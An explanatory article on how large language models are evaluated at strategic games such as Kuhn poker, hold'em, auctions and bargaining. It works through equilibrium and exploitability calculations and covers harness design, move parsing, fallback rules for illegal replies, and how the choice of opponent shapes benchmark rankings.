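# How well large language models play strategic games such as poker, auctions, bargaining and voting, and how they are tested

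## What is strategic reasoning, and what would count as doing it well?

Strategic reasoning is choosing an action when the result also depends on what other people choose. A bidder at an auction and a poker player with a weak hand both need some idea of what their opponents will do, and their opponents are in the same position. Game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies such situations. Game theorists call all of them games, including auctions.

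Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are trained on vast amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. For several years researchers have been making them play poker, bid, bargain and vote. One reason is practical. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) notes that experimenters have already had models run small shops and trade in simulated marketplaces. Games are also useful for measurement because they have exact rules and a score, so a fluent explanation cannot stand in for a good move. *GTBENCH* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early suite of ten text games, favors board and card games over role play because in role play a model's command of language may hide a lack of reasoning.

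Feng, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios*, say that a model playing a game has to understand the situation, infer what the other players will do, and respond appropriately. Game theory has more than one definition of an appropriate response, and a model can do well by one and badly by another.

### The vocabulary

Each player in a game tries to maximize a payoff, such as chips, money or points. When the game involves chance, such as cards or dice, the payoff that matters is the average over many plays. Players can also differ in their information, which is what they know when they choose. Both chess players see the whole board, but poker is an imperfect-information game because players cannot see their opponents' cards. A poker player cannot distinguish two situations that differ only in the opponent's cards, and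 so has to act the same way in both.

A strategy specifies what a player does in every situation that can arise, so "bet with a king" is only part of one. A mixed strategy chooses among actions at random with set probabilities, such as playing rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each. A best response is the strategy that earns the most against the strategies the other players are using. In an example from an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, the opponent plays rock half the time and scissors half the time. The best response is to play rock every time, which wins half the rounds and ties the rest.

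A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose among the three moves at random with equal probability.

Game theorists also use regret and exploitability to measure shortcomings in play. Regret is the payoff a player loses in a single decision by not taking the best available action, given how the others play. Exploitability applies to a whole strategy and measures how much it loses, relative to equilibrium, against an opponent who plays the best response to it. In rock-paper-scissors with a stake of one chip, always playing rock has an exploitability of one chip per round, because the opponent can always play paper. Choosing among the three moves at random with equal probability has an exploitability of zero.

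### Kuhn poker

Real poker is too large to work through by hand. In 1950 the mathematician Harold Kuhn reduced it to three cards and a single bet in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*. The resulting game, now called Kuhn poker, keeps much of what makes poker hard.

Two players each put in an ante of 1 chip and take one card from a deck of jack, queen and king, with the king highest. The third card stays face down. The first player either checks (passes without betting) or bets 1 chip. After a bet, the second player can fold and give up the ante, or call by matching the bet, in which case the higher card wins. After a check, the second player can also check or bet 1 chip. If both check, the higher card wins the antes. If the second player bets, the first player must fold or call. Nobody can raise, so every hand ends with one player up 1 or 2 chips.

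There are six possible deals, and each can run five ways, which makes thirty possible plays. Even in this small game, the first player has 27 strategies without randomising, and the second player has 64. Most of them contain blunders. Nobody should fold a king to a bet or call with a jack. Less obviously, the first player should not open by betting a queen. The second player will fold a jack and call with a king, so the bet wins nothing extra against the jack and loses an extra chip against the king. Checking the queen and calling later loses the same amount against a king, and it may catch a bluff with a jack. Once Kuhn had ruled out moves like these, 8 strategies remained for the first player and 4 for the second.

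What is left is a question of frequency. How often should a player bluff, that is, bet the jack in the hope that a queen folds? And how often should a player with a queen call? The equilibrium answers are these, where *a* can be any number from 0 to 1/3:

| Card | First player, opening | First player, facing a bet after checking | Second player, after a check | Second player, facing a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
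| Jack | bets with probability *a* | folds | bets with probability 1/3 | folds |
| Queen | checks | calls with probability *a* + 1/3 | checks | calls with probability 1/3 |
| King | bets with probability 3*a* | calls | bets | calls |

The thirds come from making the other player indifferent. Take a first player who holds the jack. Checking loses the ante, −1, whatever happens next. Betting loses 2 against a king. Against a queen it wins 1 if the second player folds and loses 2 if the second player calls. If the second player calls with queens with probability *c*, the bet earns on average

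½ × (−2) + ½ × [(1 − *c*) − 2*c*] = −1 + ½(1 − 3*c*),

which equals −1 exactly when *c* = 1/3. If the second player called less often than that, the first player would do best to bet every jack; if more often, to bet none.

The same kind of reasoning determines how often the second player bluffs. A first player who has checked a queen and now faces a bet loses 1 by folding. Calling loses 2 to a king and wins 2 from a jack. The second player always bets the king and bets the jack with probability *b*, so calling earns (−2 + 2*b*)/(1 + *b*) on average, which equals the −1 from folding when *b* = 1/3. The same calculation explains why the first player bets three kings for every jack.

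With *a* = 0, when the first player always checks at the start, the value of the game is easy to add up:

| First player's card | Second player's card | First player's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | −1 |
| Jack | King | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | +2/3 |
| Queen | King | −4/3 |
| King | Jack | +4/3 |
| King | Queen | +1 |

The six results sum to −1/3, and since the deals are equally likely, the first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average. The loss is the same for every other permitted value of *a*. Kuhn thought it plausible that the first player loses because of having to take the initiative.

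He also found that the solution depends on the size of the bet. If the bet is twice the ante instead of equal to it, the first player never bluffs, always checks the king at the start and never calls with a queen, and the game becomes exactly even. A player who has memorised the usual solution would play this version badly.

### Why a player who never bluffs becomes readable

Suppose the second player follows the equilibrium except that they never bet a jack. A bet after a check now always means a king, so the first player's best response is to fold every queen to a bet, bet every king, and check everything else. With a jack, the first player still averages −1. With a queen, the average is 0, since they win one chip against a jack and lose one by folding to a king. With a king, the average is 7/6, since the second player folds a jack, which wins the first player 1 chip, and calls with a third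 of queens, which makes the average win against a queen 4/3. Over the three cards, the first player averages +1/18 per hand, compared with −1/18 at equilibrium. The second player's refusal to bluff therefore has an exploitability of 1/9 of a chip per hand.

At equilibrium, the second player gets the same average payoff from betting a jack as from checking it. Bluffing with jacks helps by raising the payoff from betting kings, because an opponent holding a queen would never call if the second player never bluffed.

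The first player collects this money only by changing strategy. A first player who stays at the equilibrium still loses exactly 1/18 per hand to the opponent who never bluffs. That player does better with a queen, because there are no bluffs to face, and worse with a king, because there are no bluffs to catch, and the two effects cancel. Never bluffing can be called a frequency mistake, an acceptable action taken too often or too rarely, which only an adapting opponent punishes. Folding a king is an expected-value mistake because it loses on average even against an equilibrium opponent. Testing a model against an equilibrium player will reveal expected-value mistakes but can miss frequency mistakes entirely.

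### Three standards of good play

Consider again a first player who has checked a queen and faces a bet. What is the right move?

If good play means matching the equilibrium, the player should call with probability *a* + 1/3, no matter who is betting. Researchers can check whether a strategy meets this standard by computing its exploitability, or by playing it against a solver, a program that approximates an equilibrium.

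If good play means earning the most from the actual opponent, the same player should never call against someone who never bluffs, and should always call against someone who bets every jack. Adapting in this way can earn much more than equilibrium play. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, built fixed, flawed opponents for Kuhn poker to train a program to exploit them. One, "Nit", bets and calls only with kings. Averaged over both seats, an equilibrium player wins nothing from Nit, while the best response wins 0.25 chips per hand. Another, "Folder", never puts in a chip beyond the ante. The equilibrium strategy in their comparison won about 0.14 chips per hand from Folder, while a player who bets every time wins a full chip.

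That extra income carries a risk. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built the poker program Pluribus, warn that a player who leaves equilibrium to exploit someone generally becomes exploitable in turn, because the opponent can change strategy at any moment. In Kuhn poker, if the second player notices that the first now folds every queen and never bets a jack, the second can switch to betting every jack after a check and folding queens to any bet. The first player, who had been winning 1/18 per hand, then loses 1/3 per hand, six times the equilibrium loss.

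A tournament sets a third goal, the best total against a field of rivals, which can make a different play correct for the same card and the same bet. If half the players never bluff and the other half bet every jack, and the first player can't tell which kind of opponent it faces, the field as a whole bluffs with half its jacks. That is above the break-even rate of a third, so the first player should call with every queen, even though this is the worst possible policy against the half that never bluffs.

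Real tournaments also show this split. The University of Alberta (2006) published results from an early contest between poker programs. Monash's program did best against one called Teddy, winning +1170, nearly three times the +410 that Alberta's own program won. Yet Monash lost heavily to the other two programs and averaged −30 overall, while Alberta averaged +390. Bluffbot beat Monash, Monash beat Teddy, and Teddy beat Bluffbot, which shows that head-to-head results don't always produce a consistent ranking.

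A program's ranking also depends on how the organisers combine the scores. The Annual Computer Poker Competition ranked programs both by total winnings and by an instant runoff, which repeatedly drops the weakest entrant and counts again. In one year's two-player no-limit event, the programs too close to separate were Nyx, Prelude and Slumbot by total winnings, and Prelude, Hyperborean and Slumbot by runoff. Winning heavily against weak entrants raises a program's total winnings, but that advantage disappears in a runoff. The essay *Simplified Poker* describes a class whose students submitted programs for Kuhn poker, scored on average chips won in 50-hand matches. Its author, who had seen the entries play, remarked that one could do much better than Nash against that field. A reader objected that 50 hands may be too few to find out what an opponent is doing wrong. That seems a fair worry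 about adaptive play, but less so about a fixed strategy aimed at the mistakes beginners usually make.

Tests of LLMs have used all of these standards, sometimes on the same models. Shadarevian and colleagues ran a tournament among twelve models on 50 generated card games. They also had ten of the models play against computed equilibria on the 27 games the researchers could solve. On a few games, they measured how close models came to the best response against programs with a fixed strategy.

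### When equilibrium is a safe standard

In two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, equilibrium play has a strong claim to count as playing well. The opponent's equilibrium strategy is already a best reply, so any other strategy earns the opponent the same or less, and the equilibrium player gains whatever the opponent gives up. In Kuhn poker, an equilibrium player averages at least −1/18 in the first seat and at least +1/18 in the second, and so cannot lose on average if the seats alternate. Every equilibrium gives the same guarantee, whether *a* = 0 or *a* = 1/3, so a player can compute and use any of them without coordinating with the opponent. The guarantee is only against losing, and in rock-paper-scissors equilibrium play never does better than tie on average. In larger games, though, opponents often make mistakes that lower their expected winnings, and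 an equilibrium player profits from these without having to notice them.

Much of this fails with more than two players. Brown and Sandholm give the example of the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many, and players who each work one out alone will probably not end up evenly spaced. Equilibria also become harder to compute. Kuhn poker with three players and four cards is still a tiny game, but *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) reports that finding its equilibria analytically is not trivial and that the known ones form an infinite family. In some of them, the second player can shift money from one rival to the other at no cost to itself while everyone remains in equilibrium,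 and no player can guarantee a good result against that. For six-player poker, Brown and Sandholm aimed to beat strong humans consistently instead of finding an equilibrium.

Bargaining has this difficulty even with only two people. Suppose two players each write down a demand for part of 10 coins. If the demands add up to 10 or less, both get what they asked for; otherwise they get nothing. Then 5 and 5 is an equilibrium, but so are 7 and 3, and 1 and 9. A player who aims at one of these while the partner aims at another may get nothing, and the rules alone can't settle which one to expect. Custom and talk often settle it. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, found the same problem in a board game where seven players make and break alliances. Their algorithm, trained by playing against itself, was superhuman in two-player versions of the game. With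 several humans at the board it did poorly, even when nobody could send messages, because it did not play as human allies expected.

### Programs built for one game

Computer programs played some of these games very well before LLMs were tried on them. Libratus beat human champions at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017, according to the review *Let's Read*, and Pluribus beat elite professionals at the six-player game in 2019. Pluribus learned its basic strategy by playing against copies of itself. After each simulated hand, it reviewed one player's decisions and calculated how much more or less every other action would have earned. It kept a running total of this difference, called regret, for each action and chose high-regret actions more often in later hands. In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategy from this procedure converges to a Nash equilibrium, and most poker solvers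 use some form of it. Computing Pluribus's basic strategy took eight days on one 64-core server, which cost about $144 to rent.

Cicero, the Diplomacy program that Bakhtin and colleagues presented in 2022, played 40 games in an anonymous online league. It scored more than double the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than once. This was human-level but not superhuman play. Its language model wrote the messages, while a separate planning engine, trained on Diplomacy, chose the moves.

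Each of these programs had its game built in, so Pluribus could not have played a hand of Kuhn poker without new code. An LLM starts with general training and a page of rules. That training may have included a lot of text about poker, or none about the game it is given. In the usual test, it has no solver or practice hands, and it must give its next move as text.

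## How is a game turned into text, and the model's reply into a legal move?

A language model reads and writes text, so researchers put a program, called the harness, between the model and the game. The harness describes the situation in words and symbols, sends the description to the model, and converts the reply into a move. A fault in any of these steps can show up in the results as bad play.

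### One decision, step by step

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) includes its full prompt, so a reader can follow a decision from start to finish. The benchmark matches language models against a near-equilibrium poker program from GTO Wizard, a company that sells poker training software. The game is two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player holds two private cards and can combine them with up to five face-up shared cards. The players bet before any shared cards appear, then again after the first three (the flop), the fourth (the turn) and the fifth (the river). Both players begin every hand with 20,000 chips, and forced bets of 50 and 100 chips, the small and big blinds, start the pot.

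The prompt begins by giving the model the role of an expert poker player and the goal of maximizing expected value against a program that approximates an equilibrium. Provost and colleagues leave out the rules of poker because they rely on the models having learned them in training. The prompt then lists the betting round, the shared cards, the pot, and each player's position and remaining chips. The harness stores both players' cards, so it must remove the opponent's before sending the prompt.

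The prompt then gives the history of the hand in short codes. Suppose the small blind raises to 200, the big blind raises to 800, and the small blind calls. The prompt shows this as b200, b800, c, then an underscore for the end of the round. If the big blind then checks on the flop, the small blind bets 1,600 and the big blind calls, the prompt adds k, b1600, c and another underscore. The number after a "b" is the player's total for that round, so "b800" means a raise to 800, not by 800. The sample history in the prompt mistakenly ends with three checks on the river, when two finish the round, but this probably didn't affect play.

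On the turn, the player in the big blind would now see a pot of 4,800 and a stack of 17,600. The list of legal actions would contain "k" for a check and "b" for a bet, with the smallest and largest bet allowed. The model must answer in JSON, a standard format of named fields that programs can read. One field holds a sentence or two of reasoning, another the action code, and a third the amount for a bet. A valid reply here might contain a remark about the hand, the code "b" and the number 2400.

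The harness's parser then extracts the fields. The harness checks that "b" is on the list and that 2,400 lies within the range. If so, it moves the chips, gets the opponent's answer, deals the river when the betting is over, and writes a new prompt for the next decision. Provost and colleagues don't state how the harness handles a reply that fails a check, which can change a model's score.

### Free text, menus and structured replies

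The most natural design lets models write whatever they like and searches the text for a move. The search can miss real agreements, as Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) found in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* They had two copies of a model divide 100 units each of two goods by talking freely, while a program looked for numbers and the word ACCEPT. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, they first measured deals in 70% of negotiations. After they repaired the search rules, a new run of 30 negotiations gave 90%. They then read the three remaining failures and found that two were real agreements, so the true rate for that run was about 97%. In one, the agents had spelled out the agreed division without writing ACCEPT. In the other, the word was on the same line as the numbers, and the program recognized it only on a line of its own.

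Albayaydh and Zhao's auction test had a similar fault. The parser took the first number in a reply as the bid when it should have taken the last, so a model that numbered its reasoning steps could appear to bid 1. Readers who see only a table of results cannot tell whether the model bid badly or the parser misread its reply. Albayaydh and Zhao caught the error, fixed the parser and reran the test.

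Giving the model a menu of legal actions avoids most of these problems. Duan and colleagues instruct each model to choose a listed move and wrap it in angle brackets, which makes the move easy to find in the reply. The menu also makes the test easier, since the model no longer has to work out what the rules allow. Shadarevian and colleagues also leave out any action whose stated cost the player cannot afford. Menus work less well for amounts, so the poker prompt gives a range, from 100 to 17,600, and asks for a number instead of listing every possible bet.

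Structured replies such as JSON work well for moves that include an amount, and they can be combined with a menu of options. When Albayaydh and Zhao required JSON messages, every two-agent negotiation ended in a measured deal, for both models tested. The improvement over free text may come partly from the models behaving differently when given a protocol, not only from easier parsing.

In bargaining, it can also be unclear whether a remark such as "I could live with six" is an offer. Duan and colleagues split each round of their negotiation game into a proposal, which the opponent can accept, and an utterance. According to the prompt, the utterance is what the player wants to tell the opponent and need not reflect its real intent. Both consist of three numbers, for peppers, strawberries and cherries, so a model can bluff about what it wants but can't argue for it. Albayaydh and Zhao define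 separate message types for making an offer, accepting one and walking away, and an acceptance must identify the offer it refers to. Both designs let the harness identify exactly which deal to score.

### What the prompt gives away and what it leaves out

In Duan and colleagues' auction, the prompt forbids a mistake that the test should detect. Two bidders submit secret bids, and the higher bidder wins and pays that bid. The most basic error is to bid more than the item is worth to you, because winning then loses money. But the prompt describes the bidder's value as a budget and forbids any bid above it, so a model that follows instructions can't make this error. If a model overbids anyway, the bid is presumably illegal, and Duan and colleagues count only matches in which every move is legal. Their auction scores can therefore measure how far below its value a model bids, but not whether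 it would avoid overbidding without being told to. A better prompt would state the value, set a separate, larger budget, and let the model overbid.

Their prompt for Kuhn poker has the opposite fault. It explains the three cards and the two possible moves but leaves out the ante and the bet size. The right play depends on both, since the first player should never bluff when the bet is twice the ante. The prompt names the game, so a model may have learned the usual stakes in training, but otherwise it has to guess them.

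Rules written for a new game can also be wrong. Shadarevian and colleagues generate each rulebook automatically by joining the text for each component of the game, then send the whole rulebook to the model. The rulebooks range from about 8,600 to nearly 39,000 characters. When the researchers and LLM auditors compared the 50 rulebooks with the program that runs the games, they found discrepancies in 34. Most were omissions, such as not mentioning that a card for the auction winner is chosen at random, but 12 rulebooks gave the wrong time for deducting a cost.

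To catch such errors, they had a model rebuild each game from its rulebook alone and compared the copy with the original. In a test, this method caught 66 of the 68 harmful discrepancies they had planted. They also replayed 542 matches with corrected text and software, and the models made the same decisions as before 84 to 94% of the time. The same models repeat their answer to an identical prompt only slightly more often, 88 to 97% of the time, so the faulty wording seems to have had little effect in this case.

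### When the reply is not a legal move

Some replies can't be turned into a legal move, however clear the instructions are. In an example from Duan and colleagues, a model playing Nim, a game of removing matches from piles, wrote that three matches were left and then tried to take six. The harness needs a fallback rule for such replies.

Shadarevian and colleagues first try a strict parser, then a lenient one that repairs small formatting errors. If neither finds a legal action, their harness plays a random legal move. It reduces a bet that is too large to the maximum, and replaces one that is too small or unreadable with a random legal amount. Seven of their twelve models never needed the random move. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, needed it for 79 of 23,734 moves, or 0.33%, which affected 0.8% of its matches. Among these models, giving legal answers had little to do with playing well.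 GPT-5.4, one of the best players in the tournament, needed the random move 13 times, while Llama 3.3 70B finished last by a wide margin without needing it once in 25,945 moves.

A random fallback can also hide faults in the harness. Shadarevian and colleagues had to replay 45 matches because a parser bug turned some legal answers into random moves and another fault garbled rulebooks in one session. They could trace the damage because they had recorded each fallback.

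Duan and colleagues instead discard any match with an illegal move and keep playing until they have 50 valid ones. They report a completion rate, which is 50 divided by the number of matches this took. For the 2023-era models in their table, the averages over ten games run from 90 to 100%, but single games go much lower. The worst case is Breakthrough, a board game in which players race to get a piece across:

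| Model | Breakthrough, move only | Breakthrough, reasoning first | Average over ten games, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama-2-70b | 100% | 64% | 90% |
| CodeLlama-34b | 89% | 58% | 92% |

The two weaker models spoiled many more matches when they wrote out their thoughts before moving. These are percentages of matches, so they look worse than percentages of moves would. If a model makes ten moves in a match, a completion rate of 58% means that roughly 5% of its moves are illegal. That is still about sixteen times the worst rate that Shadarevian and colleagues found in 2026.

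Discarding unfinished matches can skew a model's score. CodeLlama needed about 86 matches of Breakthrough to complete 50, and the 36 or so that were discarded were probably not typical, because a long match gives a model more chances to lose track of the board. The published score then covers only the matches in which CodeLlama kept track, so it overstates how well the model plays.

Another option is to let the model try again. In one version of their negotiation, Albayaydh and Zhao put a checker between the agents that returns an invalid message to its sender with an error report. The checker flags an offer that is legal but worse for the agent than its own previous offer, but still delivers it. This seems right, because a harness that also blocked bad offers would be doing some of the bargaining. Retries help models that make formatting errors, so a fair comparison should give every model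 the same retry limit and count how many retries each one used.

A harness could also fold the hand for the model or make it forfeit the match. The published poker results give a sense of how much depends on this choice. Poker players measure results in big blinds won or lost per hundred hands, written bb/100. The best model in Provost and colleagues' test, GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting, lost 16 bb/100. A simple program that always folded lost 64.6, and one that acted at random lost 284.9. Now suppose that a model of GPT-5.3's strength spoils 5% of its hands with illegal replies. If those hands cost what they would cost the folding program, its result is

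0.95 × (−16) + 0.05 × (−64.6) ≈ −18.4.

The other rules work the same way:

| Treatment of spoiled hands | Result (bb/100) |
|---|---|
| Discard them | −16.0 |
| Score them like the player who always folds | −18.4 |
| Score them like the random player | −29.4 |
| Forfeit the full stack of 200 big blinds | about −1,015 |

The first and third models in the study were only 2.2 big blinds per 100 hands apart. If only the leader spoiled hands with invalid replies, it would drop to third under a rule that folds those hands and to fifth under one that substitutes random play. Under the random-play rule, spoiling 0.8% of hands would be enough to erase the gap between first and third.

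The calculation simplifies by treating a spoiled hand as though the fallback had played all of it, when a real harness usually replaces only one decision. Folding a hand that the model would have folded anyway changes nothing, while a random all-in bet can lose the whole stack. Spoiled hands may also differ from the average, because long hands contain more decisions that could fail and tend to have larger pots. Even so, a table of poker results that omits the fallback rule and the failure rate could have errors as large as the differences between the top models.

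### Legal moves based on misread cards

A model can return valid JSON with a legal action and still have misread its cards. A parser can't detect this, so the harness plays the move as usual. Provost and colleagues could detect such errors only because they had asked the model for a sentence of reasoning with each action.

They found that GPT-5.3 misdescribed about 2% of its hands, mistaking two cards of different suits for cards of the same suit, or the reverse. Two cards of the same suit are worth somewhat more because they make a flush more often. The error usually began before the flop and persisted for the rest of the hand. Every model they tested made this error.

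The notation may be part of the reason the model mistakes unsuited hands for suited ones. The harness writes the queen of diamonds and nine of spades as "Qd9s". Poker players write "Q9s" for a queen and nine of the same suit, with the "s" meaning "suited". In all five examples of the error that Provost and colleagues print, the second card is a spade. Five examples prove little, but it would be easy to write the cards out in words and see whether the errors become rarer. If they do, the notation explains some of the apparently weak play.

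Other misreadings are harder to attribute to the notation. GPT-4, released in 2023, misread three fives among the shared cards as five fives and concluded that the hand would end in a tie. Claude Opus 4.5 misread an eight as a king and reasoned about a nonexistent pair of kings. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) cite a hand in which Claude Opus 4.6 held a four and a seven and had made at least three fours, but described its cards as a king and queen with no pair. Provost and colleagues think such errors explain some of the models' losses but not all.

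The same thing happens in board games. Duan and colleagues reviewed 157 of GPT-4's turns by hand and sorted its errors into overlapping categories. About 10% involved misreading the position, while 45% involved forming a reasonable plan and then choosing a move that didn't carry it out. A score based on wins and losses doesn't distinguish this second kind of error from a bad plan.

One remedy is to have ordinary software read the cards. Li and colleagues built a scaffold, meaning the prompts and code around the model, that works out what kind of hand the player holds and how much pressure the betting has put on it. The scaffold then selects relevant advice from a library written by poker experts, narrows the list of actions to those that fit the situation, and ensures that the final choice is legal. With the scaffold, the three models they tested lost 49 to 61% less to GTO Wizard's program.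 These results measure the model and the scaffold together, and much of the poker knowledge is in the scaffold.

### Having the model write the player

A model doesn't need to exchange prompts and replies during play if it writes a program that plays the game. *Husky Hold'em Benchmark* (Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) had models build complete poker bots, revising each one in five stages, and entered the bots in a round-robin of six-player games. Claude 4 Sonnet's bots came first. Stronger models tended to write balanced or aggressive bots, and weaker models more defensive ones. According to *huskyholdem bench*, the project's code page, the system checks that each bot works, runs it in isolation from other software, and scores it by the money it wins.

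A finished bot can play 5,000 hands for almost nothing, whereas Provost and colleagues spent $1,915 and 636 hours of running time to have GPT-5.4 play that many. A bot can also follow a mixed strategy exactly, for example by drawing a random number to bluff a third of the time. Researchers can read its code to see what it would do in a situation that never came up.

When the model writes a bot to play for it, the test also measures programming skill. A model with good poker judgment but poor programming will do badly, and one bug can cause the same mistake in thousands of hands. The bot also can't work out a new response to a surprising bet, because it has only the responses the model programmed in advance.

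A fallback rule is still needed when models write programs to play the games. Shadarevian and colleagues had three models write programs as opponents for 20 of their games. Four of the 40 programs from Gemma 4 31B were unreadable after two attempts, and the researchers replaced each with a default that always takes the first action on the menu.

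## How does the choice of opponent change the result, and do models reason about opponents?

The harness must also supply an opponent, and the choice of opponent can reverse a ranking. If the second player in Kuhn poker moves at random, a first player who always bets wins half a chip per hand on average, while an equilibrium player who always checks at the start (*a* = 0) wins 1/18. Against an equilibrium second player, the player who always bets loses 1/9 per hand and the equilibrium player loses 1/18. Playing more hands would not reconcile the two rankings, because each is correct for its opponent.

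### Random, rule-based and search opponents

Random opponents take almost no compute to run and never change, so researchers can compare scores from different years. A model that loses to one has probably misunderstood the rules. Beating one proves little, because in Kuhn poker a random player facing a bet folds a king, the best card, half the time. The margin of victory is also a poor guide to skill. The equilibrium strategies with *a* = 0 and *a* = 1/3 are equally good by the usual standard, but they win 1/18 and 1/6 of a chip per hand from a random second player.

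Rule-based players follow simple instructions, such as "bet only with a king", so researchers can work out the best response to them and measure how much of the available money a model wins. But each player tests only one skill, and a model that bets constantly will look very strong against an opponent who always folds.

A tree-search program tries out possible moves and replies, then picks the move that leads to the best results. Its strength depends on how many continuations it examines, so a win rate against "tree search" is hard to interpret without that number. With enough time, the program plays small board games almost perfectly, and a language model then loses whether it makes one mistake or many. In card games, the program also has to guess the hidden cards. Simple versions deal them at random and ignore what the opponent's bets reveal, which a good player can exploit.

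Other tests use opponents that have learned a game through practice. *Suspicion-Agent* (2023) prompted GPT-4 to reason about its opponents, and reported that GPT-4 outperformed two such programs, DMC and NFSP, without any training on the games. An exact equilibrium player cannot lose on average over both seats, so unless GPT-4 won by luck, those programs were some distance from equilibrium, and the result reflects their weaknesses as much as GPT-4's skill.

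### What an equilibrium opponent cannot detect

A near-equilibrium program gives scores a fixed reference point. Against an exact equilibrium, the best possible average is zero and any loss comes from expected-value mistakes. The losses of simple programs help to interpret the size of a model's loss. In the hold'em test by Provost and colleagues, a program that never bet but called everything lost 241.1 big blinds per 100 hands. Grok 4 lost 60, only slightly less than the 64.6 lost by folding every hand.

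Such a test doesn't detect mistakes in how often a model takes each action. Suppose a model sits in the second seat in Kuhn poker and plays the equilibrium, except that it always folds a queen to a bet when it should call a third of the time. An equilibrium first player bets three times as often with a king as with a jack. Calling with the queen therefore wins 2 chips one time in four and loses 2 the other three times, for an average of −1, the same as folding. If *a* = 0, the first player never opens with a bet, so the mistake never comes up. Either way, the first player still averages −1/18, and the model gets the same score as if it had followed the equilibrium exactly.

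Now replace the tester with a first player who has noticed the folding. This player bets every jack, checks queens and kings, and calls a later bet only with the king:

| First player's card | Second player's card | What happens | First player's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | The first player bets and the queen folds | +1 |
| Jack | King | The first player bets and the king calls | −2 |
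| Queen | Jack | The jack bluffs a third of the time, and the queen folds to the bluff | +1/3 |
| Queen | King | The king bets and the queen folds | −1 |
| King | Jack | The jack bluffs a third of the time, and the king calls | +4/3 |
| King | Queen | Both players check | +1 |

The payoffs sum to 2/3, so the first player averages +1/9 per hand. The model now loses 1/9 per hand instead of winning 1/18, so its exploitability is 1/6 of a chip per hand. The equilibrium tester would have measured this exploitability as zero.

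Provost and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their program does not adapt to its opponents, so they say the benchmark evaluates only expected-value mistakes, and they hope to add an opponent that adapts. They suspect it would find many weaknesses to exploit. For example, when GPT-5.3 is in the big blind and faces a raise, it reraises only with its very best hands, so an alert opponent would know to fold. GPT-5.3's loss of 16 bb/100 is therefore an estimate of the least that a perfect exploiter could win from it.

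Shadarevian and colleagues estimated how much models lose in their smaller card games by choosing actions at the wrong frequencies. They gave each model the same prompt ten times in situations where the equilibrium mixes actions. No model matched the equilibrium's frequencies, and the strongest nearly always repeated the same answer. If a model played perfectly everywhere else, a best-responding opponent could win about 0.06 chips per deal from these mistakes against the top models and 0.13 against the weakest. The three weakest models lost 0.88 chips per deal to the equilibrium player, so frequency mistakes were the smaller problem in these games. Hold'em has more betting rounds and much larger bets, so predictable play could lose more chips there.

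### Other models and people

Many tests have language models play each other, so a model's rating depends on which other models are in the pool. In Shadarevian and colleagues' tournament, ratings are in chips per game and always sum to zero. When the researchers recalculated the ratings without Llama 3.3 70B, by far the weakest entrant, GPT-5.4 fell from +0.64 to +0.41 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from +0.16 to −0.06, although neither had played differently. A high rating means that a model beats the others in the pool, but it won't reveal a weakness they all share.

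A single rating also can't represent a cycle like the one among Bluffbot, Monash and Teddy. Three simple Kuhn poker players show how such a cycle arises:

- The bluffer bets every card and calls only with kings.
- Nit, introduced earlier, bets and calls only with kings.
- The caller bets only kings but calls with queens and kings.

Averaged over both seats, the bluffer wins 1/6 of a chip per hand from Nit, which folds too often. Nit wins 1/6 from the caller, which calls when Nit bets a king, and the caller wins 1/6 from the bluffer. In a round-robin, all three finish at zero. If a second copy of Nit is added, the bluffer comes first and the caller last.

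Shadarevian and colleagues' results contain a possible cycle of this kind. GPT-5.4 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 by an average of 0.45 chips per game, Sonnet 4.6 beat Claude Fable 5.1 by 0.08, and Fable 5.1 beat GPT-5.4 by 0.44. The last result comes from only 80 pairs of deals and is not statistically significant, so the cycle may be due to chance.

One of the generated games shows how good play depends on the pool of opponents. It uses three cards and publicly reveals who holds the queen, so anyone who bets against the queen must have the jack or the king. GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra both worked out the equilibrium in their reasoning, which is to always bet the king and to bluff with the jack 9 times in 13. At that bluffing rate, calling and folding with the queen do equally well. In the tournament, the bettor almost always had the king. GPT-5.4 folded its queens, which was right against these opponents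 but would have lost chips against a frequent bluffer. GPT-6 Astra bluffed against Llama 3.3 70B, which called every time, and lost six chips per bluff. GPT-6 Astra had the highest rating overall but a rating of −0.95 in this game, though from few matches.

Human opponents matter because real negotiations and sales are often with people, and because people adapt without being programmed to. Their skill varies widely. Strong poker professionals are expensive to hire, and Provost and colleagues note that matches against them have had to run for weeks to give a significant result. At the other end of the range, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, recruited 195 people online to play two simple games against GPT-4, ten rounds of each. Scores from such a study depend on both how the model plays and how people respond to it.

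### When models know the opponent's strategy

To exploit an opponent, a player must learn what the opponent does and then work out the best reply. Shadarevian and colleagues separated these steps. Their opponents were programs that three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, had written for 20 of the games. In one condition, the player's prompt included the opposing program's full strategy, in code and in words. In the other, the player saw only the usual rulebook. The experiment produced 520 complete pairs of deals, with the player taking each seat once per pair.

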